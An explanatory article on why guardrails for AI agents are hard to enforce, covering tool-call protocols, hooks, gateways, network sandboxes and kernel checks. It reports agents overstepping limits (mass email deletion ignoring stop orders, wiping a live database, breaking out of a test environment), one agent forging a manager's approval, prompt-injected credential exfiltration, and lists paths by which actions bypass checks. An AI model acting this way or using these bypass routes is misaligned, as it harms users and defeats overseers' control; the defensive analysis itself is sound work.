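# Enforcing limits on what AI agents do: why guardrails are hard to attach, and what a protocol for vetoing agent actions would need

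## What is an agent action, and what would a veto be?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing actions, which ordinary software then carries out. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, an agent can send an email, delete a row in a database or run a program, so companies that use agents want limits on what the agents do. People in the field call almost any such limit a guardrail, but guardrails work in very different ways, and only some can stop an action once the model has chosen it.

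A company might give its customer support agent three tools. One looks up customer records, one sends email, and one is a shell, a program that runs typed commands on a computer. The company requires a named person's approval before any customer record leaves the company. A customer asks the company to send their order history to an accountant. The agent looks up the record and starts to email it, though nobody has approved this.

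### From the model's text to a sent email

A language model only produces text. To let it act, a developer gives it descriptions of the available tools, and the model can then write a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model never runs anything on its own; other software performs the operation and adds the result to the conversation. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same sequence.

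The program around the model is the harness. It reads the model's output, picks out the tool call and either runs the tool itself or passes the request on. Many harnesses pass it on through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for discovering and calling tools on separate programs known as tool servers. Anthropic launched MCP in November 2024. By May 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), was calling it the de facto standard, and in July the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main developer kits. Without its version and client fields, the request to send the order history would look roughly like this:

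```json
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "send_email",
            "arguments": {"to": "office@accountant.example",
                          "subject": "Order history",
                          "body": "..."}}}
```

The tool server receives this message, logs in to an outside email service with credentials it holds, and submits the text for sending. The effect, meaning the change in the world, occurs when the service transmits the email. Before then, every program along the way has a chance to stop the email, but each has different information.

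| Program | Who usually runs it | What it has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The model's developer | The conversation and the tool descriptions | Any control over what happens after it writes the call |
| Harness | The company, or the vendor of the agent product | The whole conversation and the tool calls it has to carry out | A view of what a tool does once it starts |
| Email tool server | The company or a third party | The tool's name, the arguments and the account's credentials | The conversation, and calls to other servers |
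| Email service | An outside provider | The account, the recipient and the message | The origin of the text, and the fact that an agent wrote it |

The tool server's view is narrow by design. The design principles in the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) include that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into one another. The full history stays with the harness, which MCP documents call the host. This helps privacy, but it also means the email server receives a block of text with no sign that it came from the customer database a moment earlier. The company's rule depends on whether the text contains a customer record and whether a named person approved its release, and the message has no field for either.

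MCP leaves the checking to whoever builds the harness or the server. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) page says that a human "SHOULD" always be able to deny a tool call, which in specifications is a recommendation that an implementer may set aside for good reason. The Model Context Protocol overview is stricter and says that hosts "must" obtain the user's consent before invoking any tool, but this "must" is in lower case, and by the overview's own conventions only capitalized keywords carry their formal meaning in the specification. The overview also states that MCP cannot enforce its security principles at the protocol level. In April 2026, Microsoft wrote that MCP has no built-in point where software checks a call against policy before the call runs, and introduced its own toolkit to fill that gap.

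Looking up the record was an action too. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool invocation as any request from a model that makes an outside system read, write, compute or transmit something, and it deliberately includes low-risk reads. This is the right definition for a rule about customer records, because a detected lookup is a reason to check the email that follows.

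### The same effect without MCP

The agent can also send the order history through a shell. Anthropic lists a shell tool, bash, among the tools whose calls run inside the developer's own application. When the model calls it, the harness starts a command that can directly contact an email service, or any other machine the network allows, without a tool server or an MCP message. The harness still handles a tool call, but the argument is a line of text for the shell to interpret. A single line can start a program that does many things, and the agent may have written that program a minute before, so the harness can't tell from the tool's name what the call will do.

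Some model developers also run tools, such as web search, on their own servers. A search query sends text outside the company, and the agent might include a customer's details in it. Because the company's harness does not carry out the search, it has no step at which to block the query.

An email sent through MCP, a transfer from the shell and a careless search query all count as the same event under the company's rule, even though they look nothing alike as messages.

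### Four things called guardrails

The easiest way to try to prevent that event is to include an instruction, in the text the model receives at the start of its task, not to send out customer records without approval. This changes what the model is likely to choose, but models do not always comply, and the instruction cannot block an action the model has already chosen.

A text filter checks a model's input or output and blocks passages that look harmful. An email containing an order history looks harmless. A filter could search for personal data, but a support agent's legitimate replies are full of personal data, and the text alone doesn't show whether someone approved its release.

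Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, measured a similar mismatch. Their company, Pheo, makes a product that vets agent actions, so they have an interest in the result. They examined 66,192 versions of "skills", folders of instructions that agents download and follow, from a public registry. A detector flagged 705 that told the agent to fetch software from the internet and run it unreviewed, which many companies forbid. Three scanners and the registry's own AI judge had rated all 705 clean. A hand audit of 100 put the detector's precision at 92% and found no sign of malice in the correct detections. One publisher accounted for 506 of the 705, so the total is a poor guide to how widespread the practice is. The clean ratings were not mistakes, because the scanners were built to judge whether a skill is malicious, not whether a particular company permits the action.

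Unlike an instruction, a permission on an account can stop an action. If the agent's email account has no right to send, the email service rejects any message the model tries to send. But an administrator sets the permission in advance, and it applies to every use of the account. The support agent has to send email to do its job, so its account has the right to send, and that right covers the accountant's email as well as a note about a late parcel. In practice, permissions are often even broader. The NSA describes an MCP server for the code-hosting site GitHub to which users gave blanket access, so compromised tools could read private code and publish it in public repositories.

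Surapani and colleagues point out that an agent may hold a valid credential and still lack the authority for a specific request. They connect this to the confused deputy, an old problem in computer security in which an intermediary uses its own authority on behalf of someone who has none. If a stranger asks the support agent for a customer's order history, the agent's account has permission to read the record even though the stranger does not.

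A veto is a decision, made outside the model and before the effect, that stops a proposed action. It applies to one specific action, such as sending an email with particular content to a particular address, and the next email may get a different decision. The company's rule calls for such a decision, with a person involved. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 survey by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines a prescript as a rule that people must follow before they get access to something, which makes room for human judgment about whether the access is needed. The company wants a prescript that governs release instead of access.

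### Deciding and enforcing

Carrying out a veto involves two jobs. The decision point applies the policy and sends the enforcement point a verdict, such as allow, deny or ask a person. The enforcement point is the component that lets the action through or stops it. *Access Control Fundamentals*, a textbook chapter, makes a related distinction for operating systems, between the specification of who may do what and the mechanism that enforces it.

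In the example, a program between the harness and the email server could hold the call and send the recipient and text to a policy service. The policy service would find no approval on file and return "ask a person", and the program would hold the email until someone answered. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specification describes a roughly similar design. A gateway intercepts tool calls, a separate policy engine supplies the decisions behind the gateway's allow and deny lists, and every component must deny when it hits an error (known as failing closed).

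Separating decision from enforcement lets one policy govern several enforcement points, such as one in front of the email server and another around the shell. But the decision point can judge only the facts it receives. If the enforcement point forwards the tool's name but not the body of the email, no policy can detect the customer record in that email. A "deny" also can't stop an action that never reaches an enforcement point.

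### The conditions of 1972

Security engineers have worked on a similar problem before. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share computers, and the danger was a user with legitimate access who could write and run programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported an expert panel's solution, the reference monitor. It checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. The panel required that the monitor always be invoked, be tamper-proof, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

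For the support agent, "always invoked" means that the check runs on every record lookup, email and shell command, and on anything those commands start. Saltzer and Schroeder called this requirement complete mediation, meaning that the system must check every access to every object for authority. Surapani and colleagues apply it to agents, arguing for a decision at each tool invocation rather than trusting a broad credential issued at the start.

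Anderson added that if the check is off for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security system, and must themselves be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. So a company that vets an agent's email calls but ignores the shell has in effect made the shell, and every program the shell can start, part of its security system, which is more than anyone can verify.

The 1972 report describes a real failure of this kind in GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell computer. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that restriction off, even while doing a user's work. If the operating system itself counted as the monitor, Anderson noted, then the monitor had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse, and testers had already broken into it several times. Treating an agent's harness as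 the monitor creates a similar problem. The harness handles many of the tool calls, but it also manages connections, coordinates the model and assembles its context, and anyone who relies on it as the monitor has to verify that code as well.

To be tamper-proof, the check must be out of the agent's reach, along with its settings and the records it relies on. An agent with a shell can often change files on the machine where the shell runs, so it may be able to tamper with a check on the same machine. Pheo's product is a hook, which is outside code that the harness calls before a step. Its signed log can reveal later edits to the history, but it cannot keep the agent from disabling the check. Taneja and Weber acknowledge that nothing in the product protects its installation from the agent it governs, and they conclude that a monitor must sit outside the agent's reach to be tamper-proof in Anderson's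 sense.

Under the company's rule, this condition also applies to the approval. The approval has to reach the decision point from the named person, through a channel that the agent cannot write to. If the decision point accepted a line in the conversation, such as "the manager has agreed", as proof, the agent could fake the approval by writing that line, and so could a stranger whose message the agent had read.

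Anderson wanted the mechanism to be small enough to test "exhaustively if necessary". A program that compares the recipient's address with the company's own and looks up an approval in a table could come close to that. A program that works out what an arbitrary shell command will do would be much larger, and a second language model used as the judge can't be tested completely.

The panel did think a query system was feasible on the machines of its day, at least if the people who built and maintained it were trustworthy. Users of such a system could look things up through fixed functions but could not write programs. A support agent without a shell is close to that. It has two narrow tools, and if they work only as described, a check in front of each would cover everything the agent does. With a shell, the agent can write and run programs, like the user the Air Force was worried about. Where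 the agent can do its job without a shell, removing it would probably enforce the company's rule better than any inspection of shell commands.

Many agents need a shell, however, and for those agents the company first has to find a place for the check. Some component must receive every action before it takes effect, whether the action goes through a tool server, the shell or a tool on the model developer's machines, and none of the four programs that handled the email does. The company also has to turn its rule into facts that a program can test with the information available at that place. The 1972 monitor looked up an entry in a table of users, objects and privileges. Such a table can record that the support agent may use the email account, but it has no entry for "this text came from a customer record" or "a named person approved this message".

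## Why is a written instruction to the model not enforceable?

An English sentence can express rules that a table of users and privileges cannot. The company can write "never send a customer record outside the company unless a named manager has approved it" in the system prompt (the text that the harness places before the conversation) or in an instruction file that the harness loads when a task begins. The model is also well placed to apply the rule, since it has read both the record and the customer's request. Writing the instruction takes a minute, so it is a natural first step.

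### One stream of text

Before each step, the harness combines the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the customer's messages and the results of earlier tool calls into one text, and the model predicts what text is likely to come next. A rule in the input makes a good model much less likely to write a `send_email` call with an unapproved order history in the body. But the model can still write one, and the harness then handles it like any other call, because no program checks it against the rule. A permission on the email account, by contrast, applies regardless of the model's input.

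Labels in the text mark which parts come from the system prompt, the user or a tool, and developers train models to give some parts more weight than others. This is a learned tendency, and other text can outweigh it. Surapani and colleagues point out that an agent needs permission to read an inbox, but the inbox also contains text from strangers. A stranger's email may include instructions, and once the support agent opens it, they are in the same input as the company's rule. If the model follows them, the agent uses its own permissions on the stranger's behalf, which is known as the confused deputy problem.

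A written rule can also fail because the model lacks a fact it needs to apply the rule. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, Wu and Gong (2026), who also propose their own checker, tested agents on office tasks while hiding the facts that made an action forbidden. Agents broke company policy in 286 of 300 risky runs without the rules and in 122 of 300 with general rules in the system prompt. Because the facts were hidden in both conditions, the 122 violations are not simply cases of a model ignoring its instructions.

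### How often models break written rules

When Microsoft introduced its toolkit for checking tool calls, it reported that 26.67% of adversarial prompts (12 of 45) led to a violation when safety instructions in the prompt were the only control. *Benchmark*, the description published with the test's code, divides these prompts into three groups of 15: direct orders to do damage, such as deleting a database table; attempts to talk the model out of its instructions; and false claims of authority or emergency. The test also included 15 valid requests that a control should let through. In the comparison condition, Microsoft's own software allowed only read queries and files from one folder. It blocked all 45 adversarial prompts and let all 15 valid requests through.

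Microsoft has an interest in that result, but the baseline is a bigger problem. According to *Benchmark*, the baseline "simulates an LLM with a safety prompt". Its average response time was 0.02 milliseconds, the same as the software control's and too fast for any large language model. The 26.67% therefore seems to describe a stand-in program, and it is not evidence of how often a real model breaks a written rule. The control's perfect score mostly confirms that a list of permitted operations blocks those not on it.

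Better measurements of real models come from groups that do not sell a control. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh et al., 2026) reports a joint test by the AI safety institutes of Korea and Singapore. The institutes gave three large models 12 routine tasks with tools such as email, files and customer databases, and nobody attacked the agents. The share of runs that met every data-handling criterion ranged from 36.5% to 100%, depending on the model, the set of tasks and the institute running them.

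In one task similar to the support agent's, a pushy customer asks about a late laptop and wants the supplier's name and prices, which the agent may not disclose. In Singapore's runs, two of the models met every criterion for doing the job in all ten attempts, but failed at least one data-handling criterion each time. The third model had a clean record across Singapore's six tasks, but only 60% of its runs were fully safe on Korea's six tasks, in the same institute's software. A good score on one set of tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model can be trusted with another. A language model graded the runs, and there were only ten per task, so small differences in these figures mean little.

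Where the rule is written also matters. In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 openly downloadable models in 97 workplace scenarios where an agent can't finish its task without breaking a rule. Agents broke the rule in 4.7% of runs when the user stated it in the request, and in 32.2% when the same rule appeared only in an internal document that the task pointed to. Rules about sending data outside the organization were among those that agents broke most often when the rules appeared only in documents.

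Lee and colleagues then told the agent to keep going until the task was done and sent automatic reminders whenever it stopped early, as developers often do. Violations rose to 8.5% for rules from the user and 43.6% for rules in documents. About half of the added violations came before any reminder, so the opening instruction alone could lead the agent to break a rule.

The agents had nearly always seen the rule they broke. In 98.3% of the document-rule violations under pressure, the rule's text had appeared in a tool result before the agent first used a work tool. In a sample that another language model classified, the agent had written the rule in its reasoning in 87 of 98 cases, and the most common reason for overriding it was the user's goal. One agent that needed a finance chief's signature on a regulatory return added a false note saying the chief had approved it by email, then submitted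 the return.

These rates are high partly because every scenario forces the agent to choose between completing the task and following the rule. Most emails a support agent handles involve no such conflict. Lee and colleagues also used only one harness and no proprietary models.

### Long sessions

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a session approaches the limit, the harness usually has a model summarize the work so far and then continues from the summary, a step called compaction. The harness can add the system prompt again afterwards, so a rule there is fairly safe, but a rule stated during the conversation survives only if the summary includes it.

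Summaries of an agent's session lose prohibitions more easily than goals. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 44 real coding sessions containing 269 user requirements. The next summary dropped 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. They suggest that the model keeps what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without a prohibition. The agent can also often recover a lost goal from its own files, but a lost prohibition may not be written down anywhere else.

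The loss also grows with repeated compaction. In a programming test with three rules against cheating, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth, although the summarizing prompt included an instruction to keep constraints. On average, summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 lacked 0.51 rules, while those by the older GPT-5.3-Codex lacked 2.73. However, the missing rules did not explain the cheating in these runs, because the cheating began before the first compaction.

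In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's actions changed after its context was compacted into a summary. They asked the agent to suggest emails for deletion and to delete nothing until told. It deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them. This happened in two of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the instruction, and in 28 of the 75 where it didn't.

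When Wang and colleagues restated the instruction right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. They also built a program that stores such rules separately and adds them back after each summary. It preserved over 90% of the rules in their main tests, and a company that relies on written rules should use something like it. But it only restores the rules to the model's input, and the model can still break them.

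### Two incidents

Wang and colleagues modelled their experiment on a real case. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told the agent OpenClaw to suggest what to archive or delete from an inbox and to take no action until told. This had worked on a small test inbox, but on Yue's real one the agent began deleting emails, more than 200 of them according to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026). Yue's account, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), was that the large inbox had triggered compaction and the agent lost the instruction.

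That can't be the whole explanation. A screenshot shows that after the deletions had started, Yue wrote "Do not do that" and "Stop don't do anything", but the agent carried on. Perhaps the harness did not pass these messages to the model in time. Yue ran to the computer to stop the agent by hand.

Two months later a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. According to Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026), the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, did this with one request to the company's cloud provider. Its instructions included a rule against destructive or irreversible commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asked for them. According to HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database*, the founder, Jer Crane, wrote that this rule matched both Cursor's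 system prompt and the company's own project rules, and that both safeguards had failed. The rule did not literally cover the deletion, which was not a git command. When Crane's team asked the agent what had happened, it applied the rule to the database anyway and listed its own violations. A model's later explanation is not a reliable record of why it acted, though many headlines called this one a confession.

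PocketOS also had a permission problem. The agent had found an access token that, according to Blaze Media's *Rogue AI's sudden disobedience wipes companies' data*, gave much more access to the cloud service than the company realized. Crane complained that the provider neither asked for confirmation nor kept test and live systems apart. If the token had been limited to the test system, the live database would have survived even if the model had made the same bad choice.

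A narrower permission would not have solved Yue's problem, because the agent needed the right to delete emails once Yue had confirmed which ones. But there was no way to veto individual deletions. The support agent's right to send email poses the same problem.

### What training contributes

Developers can train a model to follow rules more reliably, and differences between models suggest that this training matters a great deal. In the test by Lee and colleagues, when models were under pressure to finish and the rule was in a document, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from 2025 broke the rule in 89.7% of runs. GLM 5.3, a 2026 model, broke it in 1.0% with the same tasks, tools and harness.

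Training can also make a model less likely to follow instructions. In *CCTU* (2026), a test of tool use under constraints, every model broke at least one constraint in more than half of the cases, often a limit on the number of tool calls. *CCTU* proposes that training teaches models to disregard such limits by rewarding them for eventually finishing the task through trial and error. An extra tool call is much less serious than a leaked record, but the same incentive could contribute to both.

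A more capable model doesn't necessarily stay closer to its task either. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, models taking a cybersecurity test communicated through unauthorized channels and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It identifies a highly capable research model as the main driver of the incident. OpenAI was running the models with reduced safeguards, so the incident is weak evidence about released models. Still, the difference between gpt-oss-120b and GLM 5.3 is large enough that a company that has tuned its written rules to one model can't assume the next will follow them equally well.

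Better compliance is useful even when a company can veto a model's actions. If the model rarely proposes forbidden emails, there are fewer to block and fewer for a manager to review. For actions that no check covers, such as a search that runs on the model developer's servers, the model's behaviour may be the only protection.

### When is a low rate good enough?

Suppose the support agent handles 1,000 requests a day, and ten of them conflict with the rule by asking it to send a record outside the company without approval. If the model broke the rule in 1% of these conflicts, which was GLM 5.3's rate under pressure, the company would leak a record about every ten days. To keep leaks below one a year, the model would have to break the rule in less than about 0.03% of conflicts.

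Showing that a model is that reliable takes a lot of testing. If a model fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance that it passes *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls below 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. For a failure rate of 0.03%, the model would have to pass about 10,000 realistic conflicts without a failure. Lee and colleagues ran 194 per model in each condition. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble what the agent will meet at work, but a stranger who wants a record can keep changing the request until one version succeeds.

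Controls outside the model can fail too, but their failures are easier to deal with. In the July incident that OpenAI described, the models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet. A simple program that compares a recipient with a list gives the same answer every time it gets the same facts, however persuasive the customer's email was. If it lets the wrong message through, an engineer can look for the faulty line or the path that bypassed the check, whereas there is usually no such line to repair when a model breaks a written rule.

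Whether a low failure rate is acceptable therefore depends on how much harm one failure can do. Apache Magpie's *agent-guard*, the documentation of an open-source tool that checks agents' shell commands, notes that a model follows instruction files "most of the time", which is fine for a style preference but not for a rule against posting certain things in public. A single violation of such a rule can reveal a security flaw before the fix is out.

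A written instruction is enough to set the tone of the support agent's replies, or to have it ask for an order number before searching. Mistakes there do little harm, somebody can correct them, and nobody gains much by provoking them. But an email with a customer's order history can't be taken back once the accountant, or someone posing as the accountant, has read it. For the rule on such emails, the company should keep the instruction in the prompt and also put the decision about whether to send them somewhere the model's text cannot change it.

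## Where can a check sit, and which actions does it see there?

The company can install a check in six places between the model's choice and the accountant's inbox: around the model, in the harness, inside the agent's own program, in front of the tool servers, on the network, and in the operating system. The email service could also refuse the message, but the company doesn't run that service. A check's location determines which facts it can use, which actions it misses, and who can turn it off.

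### Filters around the model

A filter on the model's input and output is usually the easiest check to add. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells one called Bedrock Guardrails, which checks each prompt before the model reads it and each response afterwards. An administrator can make it mandatory for every model call in the company's account. But according to AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK*, a filter at this position doesn't check the parameters that the agent passes to a tool or the data that the tool returns. The recipient and body of the accountant's email are such parameters.

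The filters in OpenAI's software kit for building agents are narrower. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, an input guardrail runs only for the first agent in a chain, and an output guardrail only for the agent that produces the final output. Suppose a developer splits the support agent into a chain in which one agent reads the customer's message, a second looks up the record and emails the accountant, and a third writes the reply. Neither guardrail checks the email, because the second agent sends it.

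The input guardrail may also stop the agent too late. By default it runs alongside the model to save time, and OpenAI's *Guardrails* warns that the agent may already have run a tool by the time the guardrail rejects the input. The developer can make the guardrail finish before the model starts, but then every customer waits a little longer.

The same kit offers tool guardrails, which run before and after a tool and can reject the call. A guardrail on `send_email` would receive the recipient and the body, which is what the company needs. However, tool guardrails work only on functions the developer has defined. They don't cover the kit's built-in shell, its built-in tools for operating a computer and patching files, or any tool that runs on OpenAI's servers. A later version of OpenAI's guide adds that they don't apply when one agent hands the conversation to another, and that an agent used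 as a tool has no setting for them.

### Hooks and permission rules in the harness

Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents made by Anthropic and OpenAI, both let a company run its own script as a hook before a tool call. According to Agentic Software Engineering's *Hooks*, a developer guide, the script receives the tool's name and input, the session's ID, the working directory and often the location of the full transcript. No other position provides as much of the information the company's rule depends on. A hook can read the email to the accountant and then search the transcript for the record lookup. In Claude Code, as Anthropic documents, the same hooks also run when a subagent (a helper that the main agent starts) calls a tool, so the script can still check the email when the work is divided among several agents.

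For shell commands, the hook receives just the command line, which may be only the name of a script. Claude Code can also limit a hook to commands that match a pattern, but Anthropic describes this matching as best-effort and recommends permission rules for firm prohibitions.

Permission rules are the harness's built-in version of the same check. Before a tool runs, the harness applies the rules to allow the call, deny it or ask the user. They are easy to set up, but each prompt takes some of the user's attention. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention to each one as the number grew.

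Many hooks also fail open, meaning the action goes ahead when the check breaks. *Hooks* gives script errors, network trouble and timeouts as examples, and therefore advises against using hooks to enforce mandatory policies. The result can depend on how the check breaks. If a Claude Code hook relies on a tool server for its decision, the agent carries on when the server isn't connected, but Claude Code blocks the call when the server's response is unreadable. A company that wants every failure to block the action has to test each kind separately.

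On an ordinary installation the user decides which hooks run, but an administrator can take that choice away in both products. Claude Code's users can't disable hooks that arrive through centrally managed settings, and Codex has a similar arrangement. Codex can also fetch its central settings from OpenAI's servers, but if the fetch fails and the machine has no valid saved copy, Codex starts without them, according to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*. The administrator can avoid this by installing the settings as a file on each machine. Either way, the administrator must deliver the hook scripts separately, because Codex enforces the hooks' configuration but doesn't distribute their scripts.

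Hooks can create a risk because they are programs that run with the user's full access. Claude Code used to read a project's settings at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder, so a stranger's project could contain a hook that ran as soon as someone opened it. Anthropic has since fixed this problem.

### Policy engines inside the agent's program

A developer who builds an agent from a development kit can put the check inside the agent's own program. AWS fills the gap in its own filter this way, with checkpoints before the model reads an input, before each tool call and after each tool result. The checkpoint before a tool call receives the tool's name and arguments and can cancel the call. It can use a simple test, such as a list of permitted values, or send the text to the commercial filter.

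AWS's sample code shows that what a filter can check depends on how the developer connects it to the checkpoint. The code sends each argument to the filter separately, and only if the argument is plain text. The filter could therefore flag an order history as personal data, but it couldn't tell whether that order history may go to a particular recipient, because it never receives the two together. It also never receives arguments that are lists. The developer can fix both problems, since the checkpoint itself has all the arguments.

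*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a harness with this division built in. The model proposes an action, and the surrounding program decides whether to authorize it. The paper claims no formal guarantee of safety. An engine of this kind needs no extra server, but someone has to add it to every agent the company builds, and anyone who can change an agent's code can remove it.

### Gateways in front of tool servers

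A gateway like Microsoft's can run on another machine, where the agent's shell can't access it, and one gateway can serve many agents with different harnesses. It receives the complete request, including the email's recipient and text. Like a tool server, it doesn't receive the conversation, so it can link the email to a customer record only if the record lookup passed through the same gateway and the gateway stored it.

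A gateway is also limited to the requests routed through it. Many tool servers run on the same machine as the harness and exchange text with it directly, without using the network. If the company's email server works like this, an ordinary gateway for web traffic never receives the `send_email` call. Special gateways can handle local servers, but the company has to set up each server to use them. Whoever controls the harness's list of tool servers can add one that bypasses the gateway. Codex lets an administrator restrict that list to approved servers, which makes the gateway harder to bypass.

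*Hooks* drops its earlier advice to monitor coding agents through a proxy in front of the model. Agents had begun doing more of their work, such as editing files and calling tools, on the developer's machine, where the proxy couldn't monitor it.

### Blocking the network

A network filter lets programs contact listed addresses and blocks the rest. It checks only the address, so it works equally well on a command the model has just written. Codex starts with network access off, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. When OpenAI's own staff use Codex, a central policy allows expected destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*.

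This is probably the best control available for the support agent's shell. If the agent can send email through its email tool, the shell doesn't need to contact the outside world, so the company can block all the shell's outside connections without inspecting the commands it runs.

In February 2026, Anthropic ran a test on its own staff in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked routine but included a request to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. Defences that check for departures from the user's wishes could not catch this, because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the network and on readable files would have stopped it.

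A network filter checks where a request is going but not what it is for. The one built into Claude Code reads the name of the requested site but doesn't decrypt the traffic, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, the filter had to allow Anthropic's own servers because the product can't work without them. An outside researcher reported that a malicious file in the user's folder could get Claude to upload other files to an attacker's account on those servers. The filter allowed the upload because the address was on its list. Anthropic then added a proxy that inspects these requests and accepts only those carrying the session's own credential. Similarly, a filter that lets the support agent reach the email service allows the accountant's email whether or not the manager has approved it.

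A filter covers only the programs that run inside it. Claude Code applies its filter through a sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system places on shell commands and any programs they start. According to Anthropic, the harness's own file and web tools, local tool servers and hooks all run outside the sandbox. The sandbox is off by default. If it is turned on but a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox unless an administrator has made that an error. A company can put everything inside one boundary by running the whole harness in a container or virtual machine, but this takes more setup and breaks more tools.

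The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* tells staff that the most common mistake is assuming the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads. A sandbox rule against reading a file stops shell commands from opening it, but blocking the harness's own file-reading tool requires a separate permission rule.

### The operating-system kernel

Programs must go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or make a network connection, so a check there can catch actions that don't appear in any tool call. On Linux, engineers can attach such a check with eBPF, a way of loading small programs into the running kernel. The kernel verifies that these programs are safe before running them. *AgentSight* (2025) uses eBPF to observe agents without blocking them.

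*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to enforce rules. The system can check a program when it starts, when it opens, changes or deletes a file, and when it connects to another machine. A privileged process loads the company's rules before the agent starts, and the agent can add restrictions later but can't remove any. The rules also apply to every program that the agent starts. ActPlane can mark a program that has read a protected file and then block it from connecting to an outside address. The company could use this to stop the shell from sending out a file of customer records, whatever script did the sending.

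Zheng and colleagues tested their own system, ActPlane, on 190 recorded stretches of coding work, 114 of which contained a violation of a project's rules. The agent broke some rules directly through a tool call and others through a script or a harmless-looking file. With ActPlane, the agent complied in 86 of the 114 cases, compared with 38 to 44 under three checks that worked at the level of tool calls. Those three checks caught almost nothing when the forbidden act was hidden in another file. ActPlane also intervened wrongly in 18 of the 76 stretches that broke no rule, though the other three did so more often. A language model judged the outcomes, and the researchers reviewed a sample by hand.

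Despite this reach, the kernel has no information about the purpose of the operations it handles. It can record that a program opened `orders.csv` and then connected to an address, but not whether the customer asked for this or a manager agreed to it. ActPlane also doesn't examine the contents of files. Zheng and colleagues surveyed instruction files from 64 software projects and found 1,361 rules for agents. Their approach suits 45% of these rules. Another 38% depend on the contents of files, and the remaining 17% concern matters such as reasoning or style that leave no trace in the operating system.

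The marking method also works better for the shell than for the email tool. The kernel treats the harness as one process, which receives the customer record, contacts the email server and exchanges text with the model's developer. A rule that blocked all connections from that process once it had received a record would stop the agent from working. If the rule made an exception for the email server, the unapproved email would go through.

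ActPlane slowed a replay of an agent's work by 1.9% with 32 rules loaded, and with 100 rules the slowdown stayed below 8.4% even on a much heavier job. No rule was triggered in these runs. Installation is likely to be a bigger problem than speed, because it requires administrator rights on the machine where the agent runs and a compatible version of Linux. ActPlane also has to be installed in the kernel that the agent uses. Cowork originally ran the agent inside a virtual machine, which has its own kernel, and companies complained to Anthropic that their security software on the host computer could no longer monitor what the agent was doing.

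### Fifteen paths and eight designs

Most of what is known about these positions comes from the companies that make the products. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) aims to measure which actions a control actually checks. It lists 15 paths by which an agent's choice can take effect and defines eight designs: an agent with no control, three kinds of gateway, the harness's own permission chain, that chain combined with a gateway, a policy engine inside the agent's program, and a control in the kernel.

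For each path and design, they worked out what should happen to an action. It is "checked" if it crosses a point where the control applies its policy, "prevented" if something outside the policy, such as a network filter, blocks it, and "bypassed" if it takes effect without being checked or blocked. Sometimes the outcome depends on how the company has set up its software.

The table below combines the permission chain, the chain with a gateway and the engine in the agent's program, because Toyoda and colleagues derived identical outcomes for them. It omits the agent with no control, where every action goes unchecked.

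| Path, with the support agent's actions | Gateway for web traffic | The same, with direct network access blocked | The same, with local tool servers routed through it | Harness or policy engine | Kernel, in principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to a tool server over the web: **email tool**, if its server is remote | Checked | Checked | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| Call to a local tool server (2 paths): **email tool**, if its server is on the same machine | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked | Checked | Checked |
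| Starting another program: **shell**, when a command begins | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked | Checked |
| Direct network connection: **shell**, when a command contacts an outside machine | Bypassed | Prevented | Prevented | Bypassed | Checked |
| Program left running after the tool call ends: **shell**, in the background | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked |
| Job handed to a scheduler: **shell**, for later | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Depends |
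| Direct file or network operation by the harness; use of a local go-between; request from a tool server back to the harness (3 paths) | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked |
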